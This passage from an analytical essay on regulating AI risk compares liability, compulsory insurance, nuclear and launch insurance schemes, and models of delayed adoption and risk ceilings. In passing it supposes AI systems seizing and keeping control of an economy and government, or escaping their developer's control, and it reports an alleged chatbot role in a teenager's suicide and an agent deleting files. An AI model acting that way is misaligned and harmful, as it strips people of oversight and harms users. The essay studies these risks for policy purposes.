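The developer may invest too little because its safety work benefits every agency, but it receives only part of that benefit in fees. If it has the same bargaining power as the agencies and charges a subscription, it receives half the benefit. When the agencies also train the model themselves, and the value of the developer's data grows with the square root of its quantity, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more data, but each negotiates alone.

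In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety would raise investment in safety, though a very strict one could make the product unprofitable and drive the developer out of the market. He assumes that auditors can enforce the minimum perfectly. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum could lower safety.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The agencies respond to accidents that cost them customers or bring fines, so their extra effort does not prevent harm they don't have to pay for. In the main version of the model, the developer bears no cost from accidents.

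### Liability

The law can make a developer pay for the harm it does to others, which turns third-party loss into owner's loss. If the invented developer had to pay the full $15 billion, its own loss would rise from $4.5 billion to $19.5 billion. A manager acting only for shareholders would then spend $143 million a year, the same amount as a manager acting for everyone. The developer would have a financial reason to find the best safeguards itself, so a regulator would not have to work out which ones to require.

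Actual liability covers less. Victims have to prove that the developer's system caused their losses, which is hard when an agent acts through other companies' software. If they could prove this for only half of the $15 billion, the best safety budget for shareholders would fall to about $73 million. Courts may also award less for a death than the VSL. If they awarded only lost earnings of $1.2 million per death, that alone would lower the budget to $107 million.

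*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. It adds that the company has made uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay other parties' losses without limit. These also turn third-party loss into owner's loss, but they protect only the parties to the contract.

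Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Courts mostly award compensation for harm that has already occurred, so a lawsuit over a disaster that has not happened faces an obstacle that the copyright case did not.

### The judgment-proof problem

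A developer can't pay more than it has, a limit the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might be held liable for. Such a firm has too little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for.

Suppose the invented developer would have only $5 billion left after an accident to pay the $15 billion of claims. It can then lose at most $9.5 billion, so its expected loss without safeguards is $190 million a year instead of $390 million. Its best safety budget falls from $143 million to about $40 million, and the yearly chance of an accident rises from 0.74% to 1.5%. If an accident happens, the victims receive a third of what the developer owes. If the developer would have $2.7 billion or less left for claims, its best safety budget is zero.

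The largest developers could pay for an accident of this size. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, and raised another $107.3 billion in November through the share offering and a private sale. But it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If an accident stopped its income, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the same money.

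Anthropic could not pay the full cost of a $1 trillion disaster. It could try to raise more money by selling shares, but they would be worth much less after the disaster. Much smaller losses would bankrupt smaller developers, or a firm that downloads a free model and runs it on rented machines.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which American courts sometimes judge with the Hand formula.

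In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes strict liability for catastrophes caused by frontier models. He argues that developers can prevent these catastrophes at the lowest cost, and that the risk their systems create is excessive and far greater than any risk the victims create. Victims could claim only from the developer. Trout would cap liability to keep it insurable, but set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves and require them to insure the difference.

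Exclusive liability saves legal costs and lets insurers concentrate their money on fewer firms, but it gives other firms less reason to be careful. The safeguard best suited to the PocketOS accident was Railway's delay on deletions, and a company in Railway's position might not adopt it if only the AI developer could be sued.

Strict liability also does not solve the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell showed that negligence can do better. Suppose a court would find the invented developer negligent if it spent less than $143 million a year. If it spent that much, it would avoid all claims and bear only its own expected loss of $33 million, for a total of about $177 million a year. If it spent $40 million and risked losing all its assets, its total would be about $184 million. It would therefore spend the full $143 million, even though it could pay only a third of the claims.

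The advantage disappears if the developer is poorer. With only $4 billion left to pay claims, it would do better to spend $24 million and risk a lawsuit. The court also has to know how much care is reasonable. Judges can tell whether a barge had someone aboard, but they would struggle to say how much testing a new kind of model needs.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed another way to hold developers liable when they could not pay for a catastrophe. After a smaller accident that could have become a disaster, a court would order the developer to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

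Suppose the invented developer has a 20% chance each year of a near miss, ten times its chance of the major accident. The $10 billion of claims that the accident would leave unpaid amounts to an expected loss of $200 million a year. If courts imposed $1 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer's expected damages would also be $200 million a year, and its best budget would return to $143 million. The developer could also afford to pay these damages, which it could not do after a major accident.

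This works only if the same safeguards prevent both kinds of accident equally well. The court would also have to know how many near misses occur for each disaster. With five near misses per disaster instead of ten, the damages would have to be $2 billion.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), another paper by Trout, objects that the signal to developers would be indirect and noisy, and that the damages might violate the US Constitution's due process guarantee. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $50 million of harm, a $1 billion punitive award would be 20 times the compensation. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which researchers need to know about to estimate the risk of something worse.

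### Compulsory insurance

If the law required the invented developer to insure all of the $15 billion, the victims would be paid in full. Whether the developer would also be more careful depends on the premium:

| Arrangement | Loss that the developer can save money by preventing | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $4.5 billion | $0 |
| Liability, with $5 billion left for claims | $9.5 billion | $40 million |
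| The same, plus $1 billion of insurance priced by risk | $10.5 billion | $54 million |
| Insurance for all $15 billion, priced by risk | $19.5 billion | $143 million |
| Insurance for all $15 billion at a fixed premium | $4.5 billion | $0 |

An insurer that prices by risk would charge at least $300 million a year at a 2% chance of an accident and $150 million at 1%. Every safeguard that the insurer recognised would lower the developer's premium. With a fixed premium, the developer would save nothing by preventing claims, so it would buy fewer safeguards than if it had no insurance. Taking less care because someone else will pay is called moral hazard.

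Insurers can limit moral hazard without measuring risk exactly. If the policy made the developer pay the first $5 billion of claims, the developer's best safety budget would be $40 million even at a fixed premium, and victims would still receive everything they were owed. Trout lists other methods, such as inspecting customers, requiring safety practices, and refusing claims from customers who broke the rules. He also collects cases in which insurers did these things badly, underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to hide information.

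An insurer can have more reason to invest in safety than any of its customers. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from it than the owner does. If one insurer covered the claims against ten developers like the invented one, and each $100 million a year of shared safeguards halved the risk for all of them, the insurer would profit from spending up to about $438 million a year, while each developer acting alone would spend nothing.

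Trout recommends a law that leads the few largest developers to form an insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally one they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, because that adds little outside money. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

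### Reactors

American reactor owners have had to carry insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act because private insurers would not cover the whole cost of a nuclear accident. In 2024, Congress extended the law to 2065.

The system has two layers. Since January 2024, each reactor site has carried $500 million of private insurance for claims by outsiders. If claims exceed that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, paying up to about $166 million per reactor, with a limit of about $25 million per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers add up to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any claims above that limit.

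This would be just enough to cover the invented developer's $15 billion of claims, but not the claims from the worst reactor accidents. The owner of Fukushima Dai-ichi has paid more than ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion) in compensation.

The shared layer compensates victims but gives the owner of a dangerous reactor little extra reason to make it safe. If ten AI developers shared every claim equally, the invented developer would pay $1.5 billion after its own $15 billion accident, bringing its loss to $6 billion. Its best safety budget would then be zero, compared with $40 million if it faced the claims alone and had $5 billion left to pay them.

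Sharing losses gives nuclear plant owners a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate one another's plants. AI developers would each have to contribute much more than plant owners do because there are so few developers. To create a $16 billion fund, five developers would have to promise $3.2 billion each.

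### Rockets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, sets the insurance required for each launch based on its "maximum probable loss". For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. For damage to government property, the threshold is one in 100,000.

The law caps the required insurance at $500 million for harm to the public and $100 million for government property. Above that, the federal government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today, if Congress approves the money. Congress has renewed this provision several times. The launch company is responsible for anything beyond the government's share.

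The FAA can calculate a maximum probable loss because it knows a rocket's path, how far debris might fall and how many people live below. The result also depends on the dollar value it assigns to each casualty. The Government Accountability Office criticised the FAA in 2012 for using $3 million per casualty, a figure it had not changed since 1988.

A similar rule for AI would depend almost entirely on how quickly larger losses become less likely. If AI losses followed the Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million, one incident in ten million would cause a loss of more than about $3 billion with an exponent of 2, $46 billion with an exponent of 1.5, and $2.3 trillion with an exponent of 1.1. Nobody has the data to choose between these exponents.

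Both industries rely on regulation rather than insurance to make their machines safe. The NRC sets safety requirements for reactors, and the FAA generally refuses to license a launch if the expected number of public casualties is above one in 10,000. Insurance mostly pays for accidents that happen despite these rules.

### The AI insurance market in late 2026

AI developers can't yet buy insurance on the scale of the reactor system. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to Financial Times sources cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is about 2% of the invented developer's $15 billion of claims.

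George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of insurance cover and can afford it, but nobody sells it. He has an interest in presenting the market as underserved, but Anthropic describes it similarly. In the registration statement it filed on October 26, Anthropic warns about insurers' capacity and adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted by National Law Review.

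Insurers keep coverage limits low partly because many claims could arrive at once. Suppose an insurer sells $50 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $500 million a year and will pay no more than $900 million in 99 years out of 100. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the expected payout is still $500 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $50 billion and otherwise pays nothing. It would need more than 50 times as much in reserve to sell the same policies.

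Ordinary business policies may already cover some AI losses because they do not mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent" in this way. Insurers have started to remove this coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and is considering others for AI agents.

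By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. Bloomberg Law says the rollout has been limited so far and thinks policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents, that could also apply to AI.

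Specialised AI insurance policies have gaps too. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. The latter could leave out most language models, since even their developers can't fully explain their outputs.

CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is in effect prohibited, which would make insurers important regulators of AI. This seems more likely to be true of a small company that uses AI than of a large developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to operate with little insurance and have considered using investors' money to pay claims. A fund of this kind would hold only money the developer already had, but setting it aside for victims could stop suppliers and lenders from claiming it first.

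The market for AI insurance may grow. Semafor compares AI to cyber risk in the 2010s, when insurers lost heavily on a risk they had little experience pricing, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better models. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is pressing insurers not to exclude AI and says it will advise clients to leave those that do. But since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required insurers in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their standard cyber policies, and a mature AI insurance market could exclude the worst AI accidents in the same way.

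### What a premium can signal

A developer can use its insurance premium to estimate how much its safeguards are worth, but only for losses that the insurer would pay. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount for a $50 million accident as for a $15 billion one. At the hypothetical developer's 2% risk, covering the major accident would cost the insurer an average of $1 million a year. Safeguards that cost $100 million and halved the risk would prevent $195 million of expected loss, but they would lower a fair premium by only $500,000.

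Low limits also make premiums less informative about the largest losses. In the Pareto example, changing the exponent from 1.1 to 1.05 almost doubles the average cost of an incident, from $11 million to $21 million, but raises the average payment under a $50 million limit by only 7%, from $4.2 million to $4.6 million. A developer's premium could therefore barely change even though its expected loss had almost doubled.

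Before they sell a policy, insurers often run simulations to see how frequently a model makes mistakes, according to the Hindustan Times report. This works as a kind of audit and should help with common errors, such as agents deleting files. But an insurer with $50 million at stake has little reason to pay for a long search for rare and dangerous behaviour. A search that halved the developer's 2% risk would be worth at most $500,000 a year to the insurer.

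Insurance can discourage honest reporting. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might refuse to cover a company's executives after staff had reported a safety problem internally. He presented this as a way to enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. The risk of losing coverage would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but it would also give them a reason to prefer that staff not put problems in writing.

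In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government insure AI risks that private insurers won't cover and charge each developer according to the risk it poses. If the government covered the $10 billion that the hypothetical developer could not pay, a fair fee would be $200 million a year at a 2% risk and $74 million at 0.74%. This fee would give the developer the right incentive to spend $143 million on safeguards.

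The government would have to estimate the risk to set the fee, and it has no better accident data than private insurers. It could also come under pressure to keep the fee low for an industry it wants to succeed. Still, a fee based on a rough estimate would give the developer more reason to prevent a catastrophe than free protection or no cover. Trout's argument does not extend to extinction, since no government would survive to pay the claims.

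## Harms that money cannot restore

Insurance and lawsuits pay people after an accident, which helps only if money can make up for what they lost. Money can fail to do this in three ways. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it. It is uncompensable if no payment would leave the victim as well off as before. It is unpriced if people have no agreed way to value it in dollars.

A harm can be irreversible, uncompensable or hard to price without being all three. If a fire destroys a family's photographs, the loss is irreversible, but the family may accept money for it. A death is irreversible and uncompensable, but regulators have rough prices for small risks of death. An innocent prisoner can be released, but there is no agreed price for the injustice.

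When a harm is irreversible, society may gain by waiting until it knows more. When no payment can compensate the victims, preventing the harm matters more than deciding who pays afterwards. When a harm has no market price, someone has to decide how much it matters.

### Four AI harms

People would permanently lose control of AI systems if they could never again correct them or switch them off. An analyst could price any resulting deaths and property damage, but control could be lost without either. Suppose AI systems took over a country's economy and government, ran both well, and never gave them back. Output might rise and nobody might die, so a money estimate would show a gain while omitting the loss of people's ability to change their minds about how they want to live. No later payment could restore that ability.

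AI could also help a small group take political power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and a government that could replace them with machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. An analyst could count lost output, seized property and deaths from repression, but political equality has no market price. Willingness to pay is a poor substitute because it gives rich people more say. Suppose a ruler would pay $50 billion for absolute power, and each of 10 million citizens would pay $1,000 to keep the vote. The citizens' total is only $10 billion, so the takeover would pass a cost-benefit test. It might also be irreversible, because the ruler would control the courts and elections that people could otherwise use to remove him.

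False accusations are easier to put right. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a shop's security video. They held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000. Money can compensate for lost wages, legal fees and perhaps some of the distress.

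It is less clear that money can measure the injustice. Williams is Black, and US government tests in 2019 had found that many face recognition programs produced more false matches for Black faces than for white ones. Hsu (2005), in *On the Role of Cost-Benefit Analysis in Environmental Law*, takes a middle position on pricing harm, but thinks there is no effective way to put a dollar value on the injustice of being chosen to bear physical harm on a basis such as race. The same seems true of a wrongful arrest. A dollar total would treat 100 false arrests spread across a city the same as 100 that all fell on one group.

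Surveillance often harms people without causing a financial loss. Someone who stays away from a protest for fear of cameras has no damages to claim. Estimating what privacy was worth to that person would also miss what other people lose if the protest never happens.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denied that it caused his death. Even if a court awards his parents money, it cannot compensate Adam for the loss of his life.

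A developer can still use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing suicides among its users, if each user's risk is small. At $10 million per death, a safeguard that prevented three suicides a year would be worth $30 million a year. The number of deaths prevented would be hard to estimate, because suicide usually has several causes. The $30 million also excludes the families' grief, and whether the developer wronged a vulnerable user is a separate question.

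### The argument against pricing

Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, argue that regulators should not put prices on life and health at all. Lisa Heinzerling is a law professor and Frank Ackerman was an economist. They wrote about pollution, but their argument also covers these AI harms:

1. A cost-benefit analysis has to express every important harm in dollars.
2. Some things, such as human life, are not for sale, and no sum could compensate a person for losing them.
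3. A small risk of losing such a thing is beyond price too: "One-millionth of an immeasurable or infinite value is still immeasurable or infinite".
4. The sums people pay as consumers to protect themselves don't show what they would choose as citizens for everyone.
5. The dollar total therefore misrepresents what is at stake, and society should decide by public debate instead.

If the value of a life is infinite, the third premise leads to implausible conclusions. A safeguard that prevented 20 deaths would be worth no more than one that prevented a single death, since both would have infinite value. Nobody could justify the risk of dying on the drive to work. The premise is more plausible if a life's value is merely immeasurable, but then it doesn't imply that people can't weigh a small risk of death against other things they want.

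The fourth premise is stronger. Heinzerling and Ackerman cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff, whose students opposed building a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but said they would ski there if it opened. A study of their spending would have suggested that they wanted the resort. Similarly, people who use a chatbot every day may still want strict limits on what its developer can do with their conversations.

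Philosophers call values incommensurable when they lack a common measure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. An older edition of the entry defines values as incommensurable when there is no true general ranking of one against the other. A regulator without a common measure can't add up harms but may still be able to say that one is worse, though even that may be impossible if there is no true ranking.

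Refusing to trade something is also different from being unable to compare it. In the philosopher Ruth Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, a billionaire offers her a million dollars to end a close friendship. She separates whether a friend must refuse from whether the friendship and the money are comparable. Someone might refuse because the friendship is worth more, which is itself a comparison. A society that refuses to sell the right to vote may likewise judge that the vote is worth more than any likely offer.

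### The reply from budgets

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, reviewed Ackerman and Heinzerling's later book on the subject in *Your Money or Your Life*, published in The New Republic. Like other defenders of the VSL, he thinks regulators implicitly set a price whenever they leave part of a risk in place, so they should state that price openly. Nobody proposes removing all carbon monoxide from the air, for example, because that would mean giving up most cars.

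He adds that prices can lead to stricter rules. Cost-benefit studies strongly supported the removal of lead from American petrol.

Ackerman and Heinzerling doubt that governments waste as much as their critics claim. One much-quoted study estimated that some safety measures cost up to $99 billion for each year of life saved. The government had never proposed the measure behind that figure, a limit on chloroform at 48 pulp mills.

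Sunstein's argument shows that officials have to choose between options, but not that the implicit price includes everything that matters. He had accepted something close to this in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (Sunstein 1994), where he claims that human values are plural and that no single scale measures them all. In a later reply to his critics, he defends dollar figures as useful information about welfare, which governments can't measure directly.

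Break-even analysis lets officials judge safety spending without pricing every harm. Suppose a police force could pay $1 million a year for staff to check facial recognition matches, which would prevent ten false arrests and save $400,000 in wasted police time and compensation. The remaining $600,000 comes to $60,000 per arrest, so the force has to decide whether preventing a false arrest is worth at least that much. This is still a moral judgment, but a council can debate it in public, and someone who thinks the right figure is $50,000 will disagree openly with someone who thinks it is $5 million.

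### The value of waiting

When an action cannot be undone, it can be better to wait even if acting now looks worthwhile. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights today or test the model for a year first. Nobody can recall published weights, because other people will have copied them. If the developer publishes today, the public gains $100 million in the first year and another $200 million after that. But there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, which would do $2 billion of harm from the second year onwards. A year of testing would reveal whether the model has this ability.

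Publishing today is worth $100 million on average, which is $300 million of benefits minus a 10% chance of $2 billion in harm, so a simple cost-benefit test would approve it. If the developer waits a year, the public loses $100 million of those benefits, but the developer then publishes only if the model is safe. Waiting therefore gives a 90% chance of $200 million, which is worth $180 million on average, or $80 million more than publishing today.

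If the developer could withdraw the weights completely, publishing today would be better than waiting, because the public would gain $100 million in the first year and the same $180 million on average afterwards. Waiting is also a mistake if nobody learns anything. Publishing a year later without testing would be worth nothing on average, because the remaining $200 million of benefits would only equal the expected harm.

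Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the value of keeping options open in a 1974 paper about developing wild land. An expected-loss analysis can include this value, but only if the analyst compares acting now with both acting later and never acting.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI. They make these assumptions:

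- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
- It may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. At first, people think the chance of this is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.
- When a disaster arrives, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back.
- A more capable technology does proportionally more damage.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, however much or little they use the technology.

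Each year without a disaster makes people more confident. On these figures, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when

G > μ × λ × η × H

G is what the sector would gain this year from the new technology. μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, and λ, the yearly rate at which it would arrive, is 5%. η, the chance that the sector would be stuck, is 50%, and H is the present value of the loss if it were stuck. At the start, μ × λ × η is 0.5%.

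In the safest sector, the damage after a disaster would equal the sector's output. With a discount rate of 4%, H then equals 50 years of the sector's present output, and the new technology would have to be 25% more productive than the old one to be worth using at once. In the most dangerous sector, the damage is five times output. No productivity advantage would make the new technology worth using there at first, because a more productive technology would also do more damage.

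The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, every sector should be using the new one after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, this takes almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows by 3.8% a year. This nearly offsets the 4% discount rate, so damage far in the future counts nearly as much as damage today. At the start, being stuck in the most dangerous sector would mean losing about 340 years of output with the slower technology and about 2,050 with the faster one.

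The delay applies mainly to dangerous sectors. By the same formula, the safest sectors should start using the faster technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one. The discount rate also matters a great deal. Raising it from 4% to 5% would reverse the order in which the two technologies reach full adoption, which would take about 32 years for the faster one and 36 for the slower one.

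In this model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. If regulators don't know enough to set these taxes, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

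### What would reverse the result

The case for delaying a technology depends on people being able to learn about its harms without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman think this assumption is reasonable because people can notice many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. But some harms appear only when many people use a product. It would have been hard to discover how months of conversation with a chatbot affect vulnerable teenagers before any had tried it. If people learn mainly from experience, a small trial can be better than waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying that case.

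If sectors can always switch back to the old technology, waiting has no value, and they should adopt the new one as soon as it is more productive. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse. When the damage is smaller than what the sector produces, a faster-improving technology should be adopted sooner, but still gradually.

The model shows why irreversible harm deserves extra caution, but someone still has to judge how bad the harm would be and put a price on it. The model measures all damage, including harm to democracy, in units of output, and the waits of 40 and 60 years depend on the assumption that this damage is one to five times what a sector produces. A person who thinks a lasting loss of political freedom is far worse than that should wait longer.

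### Safety goals for reactors

Regulators sometimes limit a risk directly instead of pricing the harm. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear power. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal was about one in 2 million a year. A similar goal limits the risk of cancer to 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. The goals guide the NRC's rules and are not legal limits for each plant.

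In the running example, the spending needed to meet the goal depends heavily on who is at risk. If the accident threatens 10 million users equally, each faces a one-in-a-million yearly risk, which is twice the goal's limit. The invented developer could meet the goal by spending $100 million a year, less than its best budget of $143 million. If the accident threatens only the chemical plant's 1,000 neighbours, each faces a 1% yearly risk, which is 20,000 times the limit, and the developer would have to spend about $1.4 billion a year.

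A goal of this kind needs no VSL, but it still needs the probability of an accident and the number of people who would die. It also leaves out every other harm. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but the radiation killed few if any of them quickly. A country could meet a goal for limiting deaths and still accept a serious risk of losing whole towns.

The NRC partly solves this by also aiming to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year at each reactor. That goal applies regardless of the accident's consequences. An AI regulator could similarly limit the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, without deciding what control is worth. But nobody has the failure data needed to estimate that chance.

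A limit on each person's risk can also fail to rule out a very large disaster. A one-in-2-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth gives each person the same risk as accidents certain to kill one in every 2 million people each year. Regulators therefore often distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people.

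### Gross disproportion

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported section of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

This tilts a cost-benefit test towards safety. The law sets no fixed ratio, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested requiring precautions that protect the public even if they cost up to about twice their benefit for low risks and up to ten times for high risks. A factor of two would raise the invented developer's best annual budget from $143 million to $243 million, and a factor of ten would raise it to $476 million. At that level, the last dollar spent would prevent only ten cents of priced loss.

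British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them. For the public, the usual limit is a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year. The chemical plant's neighbours would face 100 times that, so the developer could not justify that risk by showing that safeguards were expensive.

The extra spending allows for harms that the analyst has missed or undervalued, such as grief. But the calculation still requires a probability, a loss and a value for each death, because an employer can't show that a cost is ten times the benefit without estimating the benefit. Multiplying also doesn't help when the estimated loss is zero, as it would be for an AI surveillance system that weakened political opposition without any measurable damage.

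### Precaution against catastrophes

The precautionary principle allows governments to act before scientists have proved that a danger is real. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

Ackerman and Heinzerling want a stronger version, in which regulators look at the worst case and accept that they may spend too much. They compare this to American military spending during the Cold War, when the country prepared for a war that might never happen.

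Sunstein objects that the principle doesn't settle how much precaution to take. He imagines a very strict limit on arsenic in drinking water that costs $900 million a year and prevents at most five deaths. That is at least $180 million per death prevented, and the same money could save far more people elsewhere. He also points out that precautions create risks of their own. A drug regulator that tests medicines carefully prevents some deaths but causes others by delaying useful drugs. A rule that delayed all medical AI would have the same problem.

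The principle is easier to defend when regulators use it only for catastrophes. Sunstein accepts that strict regulation can serve as insurance against a possible catastrophe. A homeowner may sensibly pay $1,000 for fire insurance when the expected loss is only $600, because losing the house would be so much worse than losing the premium. A society could likewise spend more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster from which it might never recover.

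Sunstein would still want an analysis of the risks and the cost of reducing them. As with the dismal theorem, several catastrophes can each appear to justify the whole budget, so regulators have to decide which are likely enough to insure against. They also need to know whether a precaution makes another catastrophe more likely, for example by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

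### A ceiling with a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, looks for a way to limit the risk of catastrophe without letting a rival catch up. He defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In his model, a regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe in any month will not exceed a ceiling, and that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late.

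He takes most of his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures cover the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Developers use 45% of their computing power to serve customers, 50% to make AI more capable, and 5% for safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months.

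Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so its risk would have to halve almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

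Even above that level, developers need some computing power to make progress. In Gan's solution, they stop advancing AI for up to a year and use everything for safety research, then resume their original schedule. By the end of the year they have four times as much computing power, so the schedule takes an eighth of it instead of half. They can divide the rest between safety and customers.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Value of services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe at Gan's assumed productivity |
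|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | – | 0% | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% of Gan's figure | 13% | 2% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 108% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 100% | 4.1% | 8% |

If the regulator is sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, the last policy is the cheapest of this kind that keeps both promises. If productivity might be as low as 69% of his figure, only the 13% policy keeps them, and customers get no service for 30 months. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable to customers.

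Gan doesn't convert the risk of catastrophe into lost services, so although his ceiling can rule out the most dangerous policies, choosing among the rest requires an expected-loss comparison. At his assumed productivity, the policies with 2% and 8% risk both stay under the ceiling, and a regulator who wanted only to minimise lost services would choose 8%. Cutting the risk from 8% to 2% would mean losing about 9% of five years of services. That is worthwhile if losing control of AI forever would be at least one and a half times as bad as losing all those services for five years, as most people would surely think.

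A monthly ceiling on risk also permits more total risk than it may seem to. Gan's ceiling is just under 5% a month for three companies combined. If risk stayed at that level for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. His policies lead to a much lower chance because they keep risk far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Slowing down helps only if people use the time well. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn just by waiting, but in Gan's model they have to do research. If that research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

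Three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, so an early pause protects people during nearly all of the danger. Waiting until AI is more capable could make safety research more productive. Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better only if research does become more productive and early safety knowledge becomes outdated.

He assumes that developers obey the rules, that outside assessors can measure the risk, and that safety knowledge from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, learning first would require safety research to be more productive than he assumes.

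### Who sets the ceiling

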